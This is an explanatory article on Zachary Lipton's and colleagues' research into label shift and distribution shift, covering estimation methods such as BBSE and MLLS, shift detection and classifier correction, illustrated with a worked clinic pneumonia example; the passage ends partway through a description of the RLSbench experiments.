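# Zachary Lipton's research on label shift and distribution shift

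## Why a change in the data cannot be corrected without assumptions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine learning model and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason why models that do well in testing do badly after release. Zachary Lipton, an associate professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, directs the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) lab there. He is also chief technology officer of Abridge, a company that turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Lipton*. His main co-authors on distribution shift are Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola, who worked with him on his first paper on the subject in 2018, and his Carnegie Mellon colleagues Saurabh Garg and Sivaraman Balakrishnan.

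### The problem and its three goals

A classifier is a program that takes an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and predicts a label y, one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train and check it on labeled examples from the source distribution, the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the population they sampled. They then deploy it unchanged on a target distribution that may differ. They see the target inputs but not the labels, since a hospital that already knew which patients had pneumonia would not need the classifier.

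In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) aim to detect a shift in the data distribution, measure it, and correct the classifier so that it predicts well on the new data. Their opening example is a model trained in August to detect pneumonia from X-rays, when 0.1% of the patients had the disease. In January, the model marks 5% of patients as positive. The model has not changed, so the distribution of X-rays must have. But the true rate of pneumonia need not be 5%. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it is higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to classify doubtful cases as healthy.

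Detecting a change is the least demanding of the goals. If a fixed classifier starts to predict some class much more often, the inputs have changed, whatever the kind of shift, and the clinic needs only enough data to rule out chance. But unchanged inputs don't prove that nothing has changed, because the labels behind them may be different. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, which Lipton co-wrote, gives an extreme case. A classifier of cats and dogs receives the same photographs as before, but every "cat" now counts as a "dog" and vice versa. Nobody could discover the swap by studying the photographs, and a classifier that used to be perfect would now be wrong every time.

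### Two answers from the same data

A simpler version of the pneumonia story, with invented figures, shows the difficulty. A single symptom, cough, replaces the X-ray, and the classifier flags every patient who coughs. In August, 10% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia. Of the patients with pneumonia, 80% cough, and of the others, 10% do, so coughing patients make up 8% + 9% = 17% of the total. In January, 31% of patients cough. What share of all patients now has pneumonia?

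The label marginal is the frequency of each class in a population, written p(y) for the source and q(y) for the target. August's label marginal is 10% pneumonia and 90% no pneumonia, but January's is unknown. The class-conditional distribution, p(x|y), is the distribution of inputs within one class. Among August's pneumonia patients, 80% have a cough and 20% do not.

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), equals both p(x) p(y|x) and p(y) p(x|y). Each factorization suggests an assumption about how the data may change.

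Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The target distribution is then q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). In August, 47% of patients with a cough had pneumonia (8 of every 17), compared with 2.4% of patients without one (2 of every 83). If both probabilities still hold in January, when 31% of patients have a cough, prevalence is 0.31 × 0.47 + 0.69 × 0.024, or about 16%.

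Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so that q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). Under this assumption, pneumonia patients still cough 80% of the time and other patients 10% of the time. If 31% of all patients cough, the prevalence of pneumonia must therefore be 30%.

| | August | January, covariate shift | January, label shift |
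|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 17% | 31% | 31% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| Pneumonia among those who cough | 47% | 47% | 77% |
| Pneumonia among those who do not | 2.4% | 2.4% | 9% |
| Cough among pneumonia patients | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Cough among other patients | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Both January columns reproduce the observed cough rate exactly, so collecting more unlabeled patients does not help to choose between them. Increasing the sample from 200 patients to 20,000 reduces the standard error of the cough rate from about three percentage points to about a third of a point, but it does not narrow the gap between 16% and 30%. If the clinic assumes nothing, the January data fix the cough rate but are consistent with any prevalence from zero to 100%.

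The choice of assumption affects treatment. If the clinic prescribes antibiotics whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 60%, every coughing patient qualifies under label shift and none does under covariate shift. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, call the problem "underspecified" because several assumptions can agree with the same observations and still imply different actions. The classifier's accuracy is also ambiguous, since it differs between the two columns.

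Under label shift, the change can be measured with one number per class, the importance weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y), which is the class's target frequency divided by its source frequency. In the example, the weight is 30/10 = 3 for pneumonia and 70/90, or about 0.78, for its absence. If the clinic counts each August pneumonia patient three times and every other August patient 0.78 times, its labeled August records will have January's mix of classes, and it can retrain the classifier on them.

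The assumption also determines whether a classifier's probabilities remain accurate after the data change. Many classifiers give a probability for each class, and they are calibrated if those probabilities match the true frequencies. For example, among all patients given a 47% chance of pneumonia, 47% should have it. Garg and colleagues use a strict version, in which the whole list of class probabilities must match the true frequencies among inputs that receive that list. A classifier that gave 47% to patients with a cough and 2.4% to those without would meet this standard in August. In January it would still meet it under covariate shift, but under label shift it would badly understate the risk. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful, since one that gave every August patient a 10% chance of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell patients apart.

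*Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input determines the label with certainty. Given a clear photograph of a cat, for example, the probability of "cat" is 100% however common cats become. The two conflict in the clinic because a cough does not establish whether a patient has the disease, and the probability that they do depends on how common the disease is.

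### What causal direction adds

Unlabeled data cannot settle the choice, so it has to rest on knowledge of how the data arise. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed looking at which variable causes which. Their central premise is that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in that frequency gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

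Which assumption is natural depends on whether a classifier predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues give an example of the first kind, predicting from a genomic sequence how a cell will splice it. Sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be much the same in all of them. Here p(y|x) is the mechanism, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues call the second kind anticausal prediction. For example, a person who intends to write a 7 moves a pen and produces an image, and the classifier infers the 7 from the image. Here the mechanism is p(x|y). The classifier needs p(y|x), which by Bayes' rule equals p(x|y) p(y)/p(x), so it generally changes when the class frequencies p(y) do. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on this line of work, suggests that anticausal prediction is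 the more common case among machine learning classifiers.

Diagnosis is anticausal because it infers a disease from the symptoms the disease causes. An outbreak changes how many people have pneumonia but, as a first approximation, not what pneumonia does to those who have it. Lipton and colleagues use this argument to justify assuming label shift. It also makes the covariate shift column of the table look contrived. That column requires coughing to become more common among pneumonia patients (from 80% to 90%) and among everyone else (from 10% to 20%) in exactly the proportions that keep the 47% fixed, and nothing about an outbreak would cause that.

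Knowing the direction of causation is not enough, however. Suppose that there is no pneumonia outbreak in January, but a cold raises the cough rate among patients without pneumonia from 10% to about 26%. Prevalence is still 10% and the clinic again sees 31% of its patients coughing, but neither assumption holds. Pneumonia still causes coughs, but the class-conditional distribution of the other patients has changed. The textbook gives a similar example of a start-up that some of its writers once advised. The company was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students because healthy older men were hard to recruit. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. The textbook describes this as extreme covariate shift that standard methods would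 probably not have corrected. Label shift would not describe the case any better, since the healthy patients in a real clinic would not resemble the students.

Schölkopf and colleagues restrict their analysis to a cause and an effect with no unobserved variable affecting both. Lipton and colleagues concede in an appendix that when such a variable exists, neither label shift nor covariate shift is true, though label shift may still be a good approximation. In the clinic, age could be such a variable if it affects both the risk of pneumonia and the tendency to cough, and if January's patients are older. ICLR's *Professor Arthur Gretton (Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation)* describes a method for this setting that uses measurable stand-ins for the hidden variable.

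Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out label shift but can never confirm it. In the clinic, any cough rate between 10% and 80% fits some mixture of the two classes, but a rate of 90% would fit none. Richer inputs allow stricter checks. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated importance weights and comparing the result with the target inputs. A difference too large to be explained by sampling error is evidence against label shift. Covariate shift cannot be checked this way, because any distribution of target inputs is compatible with the old p(y|x) as long as those inputs also occur in the source.

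The causal account has some indirect empirical support. It implies that extra unlabeled inputs from the source should improve a classifier that predicts causes from effects but should not help one that predicts effects from causes. Schölkopf and colleagues found that results reported in three earlier studies supported this prediction, though they ran no new experiments and proved no theorems. The comparison is evidence about when unlabeled data are informative, and much weaker evidence about whether the symptoms of a disease stay fixed from one season or hospital to the next.

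### What "principled" means in these papers

In the abstract of a Cambridge talk, *Robust Deep Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Talks.cam, 2020), Lipton describes label shift as a problem "where strong assumptions enable principled methods". "Principled" has a fairly definite meaning here. A researcher first states an assumption about what the source and target have in common. The researcher then proves that the quantity of interest is identifiable, meaning that the available distributions and the assumption determine it uniquely, so enough data would reveal it. Finally, the researcher bounds the estimation error, the distance between the true value and an estimate from a limited sample.

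Identifiability should be proved before deriving an error bound, because without that proof a bound would show how quickly an estimate converges but not whether it converges to the right number. In the clinic, prevalence is identifiable under label shift because each possible cough rate corresponds to exactly one prevalence. The clinic can then use a bound to work out how far off its estimate may be with 200 patients.

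Lipton and colleagues assume that the shift is label shift, that every class in the target data also occurs in the source data, and that the classifier's predictions distinguish the classes well enough. They prove that their estimates converge on the true importance weights under these conditions, and they bound the error for finite samples. Garg and colleagues also begin with a condition under which the weights are unique, and show that without it two different sets of weights can fit the data equally well.

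Much of machine learning instead justifies its methods by their scores on benchmarks. Lipton criticized this in a September 2020 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Zack Chase Lipton — The Medical Machine Learning Landscape*. Papers typically report accuracy on a random part of the dataset that also supplied the training examples. He argued that such a score carries over only if future data come from the same distribution, which is "almost never true in practice". His example was speech recognition, which researchers had declared to be at human level, though any user could tell it was not. He called the field's handling of shift clumsy and ad hoc, and said that in his own research he asks "what are actually proper sound principles according to which you can expect to generalize".

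Lipton's objection also applies to the many benchmarks that include shifted data. In the abstract of a talk for the University of Pennsylvania's *ASSET Seminar* (2023), he wrote that researchers have proposed numerous heuristics for unlabeled, shifted data and that it remains unclear when any of them apply. His remedy is to assume a causal structure, which can make the problem identifiable. On its website, his ACMI Lab similarly criticizes methods that claim robustness without making clear which assumptions they address. In the clinic example, a benchmark built from epidemics would favor the method that gives 30%, and one built from cases of covariate shift would favor the method that gives 16%. Neither ranking would help a doctor who does not know which kind of shift occurred this January.

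A proof of identifiability can't help the doctor decide whether the label shift assumption holds, because the proof takes that assumption as given. If the extra coughs come from a cold, the method will give an estimate of 30% when the true figure is 10%, despite its guarantee. Finding out how often real shifts come close to label shift, and how much damage a small departure does, takes experiments of the kind that benchmarks provide. The ACMI Lab's stated aims include both empirical work to guide practitioners and the search for foundational principles.

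## Estimating new class frequencies from a classifier's predictions

If label shift holds, the clinic can estimate January's prevalence using a classifier it already has, even a poor one. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, makes this estimate from the classifier's error rates on labeled source data and how often the classifier predicts each class on target data. The method is called "black box" because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

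### From prediction rates to prevalence

Write ŷ for the class that the classifier predicts. The classifier sees only the input x, so the true class y can affect the prediction only through x. Label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed, and therefore q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y): the classifier flags the same share of pneumonia patients in January as in August, and the same share of everyone else. Adding up over the true classes gives

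q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y),

where the second step multiplies and divides by p(y). In the clinic, if π is January's prevalence, then 0.31 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = 0.21/0.7 = 30%, and the importance weights are again 3 and 0.78.

With more classes, there is one such equation for each class the classifier can predict. The joint probabilities p(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix C, and the target prediction rates form a list μ. The equations are then μ = Cw, and the solution is w = C⁻¹μ.

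| | August: pneumonia | August: no pneumonia | January: all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 9% | 31% |
| Not flagged | 2% | 81% | 69% |

The weights 3 and 0.78 satisfy both rows: 3 × 8% + 0.78 × 9% = 31%, and 3 × 2% + 0.78 × 81% = 69%.

Besides label shift and the presence of every target class in the source, the derivation assumes that C has an inverse. With two classes, this means only that the classifier flags the sick and the well at different rates. It need not be accurate, and a classifier with its two answers swapped would work equally well. This classifier is badly biased, since it flags 17% of August's patients when 10% are ill, but the bias does no harm because the equations already include the error rates.

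The condition can still fail in practice, for example if the clinic's classifier instead named whichever class was more probable. Even coughing patients had only a 47% chance of pneumonia in August, so the classifier would never predict pneumonia, and C would have a row of zeros and no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the classifier's predicted probabilities instead. In August, the predicted probability of pneumonia averages 38.1% for pneumonia patients and 6.9% for the others. In January it averages 16.3% overall, so the estimated prevalence is again (16.3 − 6.9)/(38.1 − 6.9), or 30%. Another option is to merge classes that the classifier cannot separate. Sampling error can also push the weight of a rare class below zero (a January flag rate of 9% would imply a prevalence of −1.4%), and Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using the weights to retrain the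 classifier.

### How far off the estimate may be

Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients in January and knows its confusion matrix exactly. The share of patients flagged then has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Solving for π divides that error by 0.7, the gap between the two flag rates, so the estimated prevalence has a standard error of about 2 points. A classifier that flags 55% of the sick and 45% of the well also satisfies all three assumptions, but its gap is 0.1, so the standard error of the prevalence rises to about 16 points.

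For any number of classes k, the smallest singular value of C, written σ, plays the part of the gap. It is the least that C can stretch a list of numbers of length one, so C⁻¹ can magnify an error by as much as 1/σ. With n labeled source examples and m unlabeled target examples, Lipton and colleagues prove that with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where ŵ is the estimate and c is a constant. The first term comes from estimating the confusion matrix and grows when a rare class becomes common, because the weights are then large. The second comes from estimating the target prediction rates. For a perfect classifier σ equals the frequency of the rarest source class, or 0.1 in the clinic. The cough classifier has a σ of about 0.077 and the 55/45 classifier about 0.014. The clinic can estimate σ from source data alone, so it can compare candidate classifiers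 before any shift occurs.

The bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting its size. It applies only when n exceeds 80 log n/σ², which for the cough classifier means more than 160,000 August patients.

With small samples, C itself is uncertain. If the clinic has 1,000 labeled August patients, it has only 100 with pneumonia, so the flag rate it measures among the sick has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 55/45 classifier could easily appear to flag 50% of the sick rather than 55%. The clinic would then divide by 0.05 instead of 0.1 and report a prevalence of 60% instead of 30%.

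Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, modified BBSE to limit this damage. Their method, RLLS, estimates θ = w − 1, the difference between the weights and their value when there is no shift. It minimizes the error in the equations plus a penalty proportional to the size of θ, so a nearly singular matrix no longer produces enormous weights. It then uses the weights 1 + λθ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the amount of data. Its error bound requires no minimum sample size and grows more slowly with the number of classes than BBSE's.

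In experiments on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), RLLS outperformed BBSE, most clearly when shifts were large or samples were small. One experiment used 1,000 source images of digits and varied the number of target images. With very few target images, a classifier trained without weights was the most accurate. Partial weights worked best with 10 to 500 target images, and full weights worked best with more than 1,000. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also found that the unweighted classifier beat both methods in some settings.

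### Detecting a shift

The same equations also give a test for label shift. Under the three assumptions, the class frequencies differ between source and target if and only if the prediction frequencies do. The clinic can therefore compare the classifier's predictions on held-out August patients with its predictions in January, using any standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Such tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows, so it helps to compare predictions, which are single values, instead of inputs such as MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each.

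Lipton and colleagues tested whether they could detect label shift on MNIST. They made training, validation and test sets of 20,000 images each and removed a varying fraction of the 5s from the training and validation sets. They then trained a small neural network and compared its predictions on the validation and test sets. When they removed no 5s, false alarms stayed at the chosen rate. When they removed half of the 5s, comparing predictions detected the shift more often than a leading kernel test, which compares the images themselves, and nearly as often as a test given the true labels. Training the network longer made detection more reliable.

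To evaluate the weights, Lipton and his colleagues drew the target's digit frequencies at random and compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which chooses weights to make the source images as a whole resemble the target images. Kernel mean matching inverts a matrix with a row for every example, so its running time grows with the cube of the sample size, and it could handle at most about 8,000 images. Within that range, BBSE's error appeared to fall faster than kernel mean matching's as the data grew. BBSE did worse on extremely small datasets because it had to reserve half of the labeled images for training the classifier.

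The test can also detect other kinds of shift, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used it this way in *Failing Loudly*. They applied many kinds of shift to MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotated images, adversarial distortions and the removal of one class, and compared several ways of condensing the images before testing. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected at a 5% significance level.

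| What the test compares | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's top prediction only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of a model trained to tell source from target | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's probabilities gave the best results overall, although most of these shifts violate the assumption that justified using them. Label shift was among the hardest to detect. When the researchers removed some or all images of one digit, the test detected the change 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. The low rate is understandable because removing even a whole digit affects only a tenth of the data.

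Detecting a shift does not show whether it is harmful. The test detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers normally treat as samples from one distribution. Rabanser and colleagues traced the difference to the 6s, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set, and judged it harmless. To tell whether a shift is harmful, they propose having a person label the target images that look least like the source images, then checking the classifier's predictions against those labels.

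### Using the full probabilities

After submitting their 2018 paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that Buck and Gart had published a version of the estimator in 1966 for screening tests in epidemiology, and that Saerens and colleagues in 2002 and Forman in 2008 had revisited it. The 2018 paper added the error guarantees and the application to very high-dimensional inputs. Saerens and colleagues used the confusion matrix only as a baseline for their own method, now known as Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS).

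MLLS asks which weights would make the observed target inputs most probable. Under label shift, the probability of an input in the target is q(x) = p(x) Σ p(y|x) w(y). The factor p(x) does not depend on the weights, so MLLS can ignore it and choose the w that maximizes the average over target inputs of

log Σ f_y(x) w(y),

where f_y(x) is the classifier's stated probability for class y and stands in for the unknown p(y|x). The weights may not be negative, and the class frequencies they imply must add up to 100%.

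Saerens and colleagues solved this by repeating two steps: using Bayes' rule to revise each patient's probabilities to reflect the current estimate of prevalence, then averaging the revised probabilities to get a new estimate. Starting from August's 10%, the clinic's estimate would rise to 16%, 22% and 25%, and eventually converge on 30%. (The first figure matches the covariate shift answer because that round still uses August's probabilities.) Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proved in *EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020) that the objective is concave and bounded, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

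Unlike BBSE, MLLS uses the classifier's probabilities directly, so they must be calibrated. If the clinic's classifier gave coughing patients an 80% chance of pneumonia instead of the correct 47%, MLLS would estimate January's prevalence at 38%, and more January data would not correct the error. BBSE would still estimate 30%. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way, so Alexandari and colleagues recalibrated theirs on held-out source data, with one adjustment for overall confidence and another for each class. MLLS then estimated the weights more accurately than BBSE and RLLS on several image datasets, including one of eye scans for diabetic retinopathy. Adjusting only overall confidence, a popular recalibration method, did not work as well.

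Garg and colleagues explained this result in 2020. They proved that MLLS converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated in the strict sense and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. BBSE also requires the second condition. Their bound on the error of MLLS has two parts. One shrinks with more target data, while the other depends on the classifier's miscalibration and can be reduced only with more labeled source data or a better recalibration method.

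Two differences could explain why MLLS outperforms BBSE. MLLS maximizes a likelihood, while BBSE solves linear equations. MLLS also uses all of the classifier's probabilities, while BBSE reduces the predictions to a confusion matrix, in which a patient with a 51% chance of pneumonia counts the same as one with a 99% chance. To separate the two explanations, Garg and colleagues built a control that maximizes the likelihood but uses only each input's top prediction. It replaces the classifier's probabilities with the class frequencies among source examples that received the same prediction. These frequencies are calibrated by construction, but coarse.

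In tests on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, full MLLS had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE, depending on the size of the shift. The control performed about as well as BBSE, so the advantage came from the finer information and not from the likelihood. In another experiment on synthetic data, the error fell steadily as the researchers sorted the true probabilities into finer bins, which supports this explanation. The two methods agree exactly in the cough example because a single yes-or-no symptom has no finer information to lose.

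One conference reviewer called the control's result a very important message. Another objected that the bound on miscalibration error could be very loose when source and target differ greatly, and that Garg and colleagues had not shown that better weights lead to better classifiers.

### Work since 2025

MLLS remains sensitive to calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) introduces LEIP, a method intended to reduce this sensitivity. LEIP first counts the classes among the target inputs on which the classifier is most confident. It then takes the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence, revises each one's probabilities using the class frequencies counted so far, and adds the most probable class to the count. Finally, it repeats the revision for all the inputs using the completed count. LEIP depends only on the most probable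 class being correct after each revision. The table shows average squared errors in the weights, multiplied by 1,000, for severe shifts on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labeled validation images.

| Recalibration | RLLS | MLLS | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Overall confidence only | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Overall confidence, plus an adjustment per class | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Separate scale and adjustment per class | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

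LEIP improves on MLLS in every row, but the choice of recalibration matters far more than the choice between the two methods, and without good recalibration the confusion matrix still outperforms both. LEIP also assumes an accurate classifier. It would fail completely in the clinic, where pneumonia is never the more probable diagnosis. The initial count would contain no cases, so every later revision would start from a prevalence of zero.

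In *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) extend the problem from a fixed set of classes to continuous labels, such as the severity of a disease, so the list of weights becomes a curve. They start with a guess at the curve, use it to get a consistent estimate, and repeat the procedure to reach the smallest variance possible within a broad class of estimators.

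All these methods return a single best estimate. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) instead compute a range for each weight that is valid for finite samples and does not require a calibrated classifier. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every target prediction rate, then keep all non-negative weights compatible with some combination of values inside those intervals. They find the smallest and largest value of each weight with linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under linear constraints. If the clinic knew its confusion matrix exactly and put January's flag rate between 28% and 34%, prevalence would lie between 26% and 34%, and the weight for pneumonia between 2.6 and 3.4. Li and colleagues prove that their ranges are never wider than those from an earlier method, which carried the intervals through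 the steps of solving the equations.

The uncertainty matters when later calculations treat the weights as exact. Li and colleagues used estimated weights to build prediction sets, lists of classes meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With BBSE's point estimates, the sets fell short of 90% when samples were small or shifts extreme. Sets that allowed for the whole range of weights stayed above 90%, but the lists were longer. They also tested street images for autonomous driving, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Even the true weights gave less than 90% coverage there, which suggests that the objects' appearance had changed along with their frequencies. The wider sets still exceeded 90%, but their guarantee no longer applied, and the margin that kept them above 90% shrinks as the sample grows.

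## Correcting the classifier when label shift holds only approximately

Once the clinic has estimated January's prevalence, it still has to adjust the probability that its classifier gives a coughing patient. It can retrain the classifier on August's records with a weight on each patient, or keep the classifier and multiply its output probabilities by the weights. Both corrections assume label shift and can do harm when that assumption fails.

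### Two ways to use the weights

Retraining minimizes Σ w(yᵢ) ℓᵢ, where the loss ℓᵢ measures how badly the classifier does on source example i. With weights of 3 and 0.78, a mistake on a pneumonia patient counts almost four times as much as a mistake on anyone else. Lipton and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a small network trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data). They either gave one class a chosen share of the target data and split the rest evenly among the other nine, or drew all ten class frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. They reported that the weighted network made better predictions than an unweighted one.

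Within a year, Lipton had published a reason for doubt. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training and then lose their effect. A large network can usually classify every training example correctly, so it never has to sacrifice one class for another. Byrd and Lipton trained networks for 1,000 epochs to tell CIFAR-10's cats from its dogs, with weights that favored one class or the other by up to 256 to 1. By the end, the share of images that a network called dogs bore no clear relation to its weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The 82% comes from majority votes over nine starting points, which favors agreement.)

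The finding bears on the 2018 experiment because some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle, so a 10-epoch run would have ended while the weights still had an effect. When Byrd and Lipton simulated label shift, weighting helped early in training, but the benefit wore off. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the shift. Removing examples of a class, instead of giving them less weight, did change the predictions. The problem also depends on long training. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, whereas its predictions took more than 100 to stabilize with extreme weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect fades, by analyzing which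 boundary between the classes the training procedure favors.

Multiplying the outputs avoids this difficulty because it happens after training. The corrected probability of class y is

f′_y(x) = w(y) f_y(x) / Σ w(k) f_k(x),

where the sum runs over all classes k. For a coughing patient, the clinic multiplies 47% by 3 and 53% by 0.78, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The probability of pneumonia rises to 77%, the correct figure under label shift. The formula is Bayes' rule, so it needs calibrated probabilities as well as accurate weights. If the classifier had wrongly given coughing patients an 80% chance in August, the correction would raise that to 94%.

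### When healthy patients start to cough

Suppose again that January brings a cold instead of a pneumonia outbreak, but the cold is milder this time. Prevalence stays at 10%, but 20% of the patients without pneumonia cough, up from 10%. In total, 8% + 18% = 26% of the clinic's patients cough. BBSE attributes the whole increase to pneumonia and estimates its prevalence at 0.16/0.7, or 23%.

| | August | January, true | January, according to BBSE |
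|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 17% | 26% | 26% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Cough among other patients | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Pneumonia among those who cough | 47% | 31% | 70% |

The correction makes the classifier worse. A coughing patient's true risk has fallen to 31%, but the uncorrected classifier gives 47% and the corrected one gives 70%. A clinic that prescribes antibiotics when the estimated risk is above 60% would mistakenly treat every coughing patient if it used the corrected classifier.

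The equation used for the estimate also gives the size of its error. If the flag rate changes by a among patients with pneumonia and by b among the others, BBSE's estimate is off by (πa + (1 − π)b)/0.7, where π is the true prevalence. Here that is 0.9 × 0.1/0.7, or 13 percentage points. A smaller gap between the classifier's two flag rates would magnify both this error and sampling error.

Lipton and colleagues' proposed check could catch the mistake, but only with richer data. It compares two averages,

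(1/n) Σ ŵ(yᵢ) φ(xᵢ) and (1/m) Σ φ(x′ⱼ),

where φ(x) is a list of features of an input, x′ⱼ is a target input, and a kernel function makes it possible to compare a very large number of features at once. If cough is the only feature, the two averages always agree, because BBSE chose the weights that make the cough rates match. But suppose the clinic also records fever, which affects 70% of pneumonia patients and 5% of the others, and that the cold does not cause it. The reweighted August records would then predict fever in 20% of January's patients, while the clinic would observe it in 11.5%. Among 1,000 patients, chance would not produce such a gap. The clinic would learn that its estimate was wrong, though not what the right one was.

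More things change in a real epidemic than in this example. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) note that as the share of positive COVID-19 cases changed, so did treatment protocols, the ages of the people infected and the genetic makeup of the virus. Any of these could alter how a typical case looks to a classifier.

### Relaxed label shift

Garg and colleagues therefore study relaxed label shift, in which the label marginal may change arbitrarily but

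max_y D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε

for some small ε. D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. One option is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. Another is the Wasserstein-infinity distance, the furthest that any input has to move to turn one distribution into the other. By total variation, the cold in the clinic has an ε of 0.1.

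Prevalence is no longer identifiable under this weaker assumption. If the clinic knew only that neither group's cough rate had moved by more than 10 points, a January rate of 26% would be compatible with any prevalence from 9% to 37%, however many patients it saw. BBSE's estimate of 23% is the middle of that range. Garg and colleagues note that a small ε is hard to verify with finite samples, and that nobody has established in what sense popular benchmarks satisfy such a limit. The definition only describes the problem, so evidence about which methods work has to come from experiments.

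### Why aligning the two populations can fail

Many domain adaptation methods are designed to make source and target data look alike. In domain-adversarial training, the best-known of these methods, an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. One classifier predicts the label from the representation, and another predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. The encoder is trained to improve the first classifier's accuracy and reduce the second's. If this succeeds, source and target representations have the same distribution, and developers hope that a label classifier that works on one will work on the other.

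*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston et al., 2019), which Lipton co-wrote, proves that matching the distributions of source and target representations fails when class frequencies change. For example, if the source is half cats and half dogs but the target is 75% cats, a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source will still call half of the target animals dogs when the distributions match. Only a quarter of them are dogs, so it will be wrong about at least a quarter of the target. In general, with two classes, a classifier that is perfect on the source and uses perfectly aligned representations has a target error at least as large as the change in class frequency.

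Their experiments matched the theory. On synthetic data with a 50/50 source and a 10/90 target, alignment reduced accuracy from 89% to 59%. They also adapted a classifier from MNIST to USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Alignment raised accuracy from 67% to 79% when the target contained all ten digits, but lowered it from 74% to 50% when the target contained only 0 to 4.

Wu and colleagues proposed a looser requirement, that no representation be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. With the largest β they tried, all five versions of their method exceeded 99% on the synthetic data. But β has to be large enough to accommodate the shift, whose size is unknown, and the requirement still allows the encoder to match target cats to source dogs. To rule that out, they assume that each cluster of target inputs overlaps with the source, as when the source has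 small and medium-sized animals and the target has medium-sized and large ones.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2020) proposed generalized label shift, which requires only that some representation of the input, not the input itself, keep the same distribution within each class. They weight the source classes before aligning the representations. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyzes another relaxation, which combines label shift with covariate shift, and extends the iterative procedure used in MLLS to label sets that may be infinite.

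### The RLSbench experiments

RLSbench tests how widespread the problem is. Garg and colleagues assembled 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including satellite photographs from different years, tumor slides from different hospitals, online comments and hospital readmission records. They formed 56 pairs of source and target domains. In most pairs, the inputs within each class change in some realistic way. The class frequencies in these datasets hardly change, so the researchers simulated shifts by leaving the source unchanged and resampling the target to match frequencies drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls the severity. They used four values of α and an unshifted target, with two random draws each, which gave 560 shift pairs.

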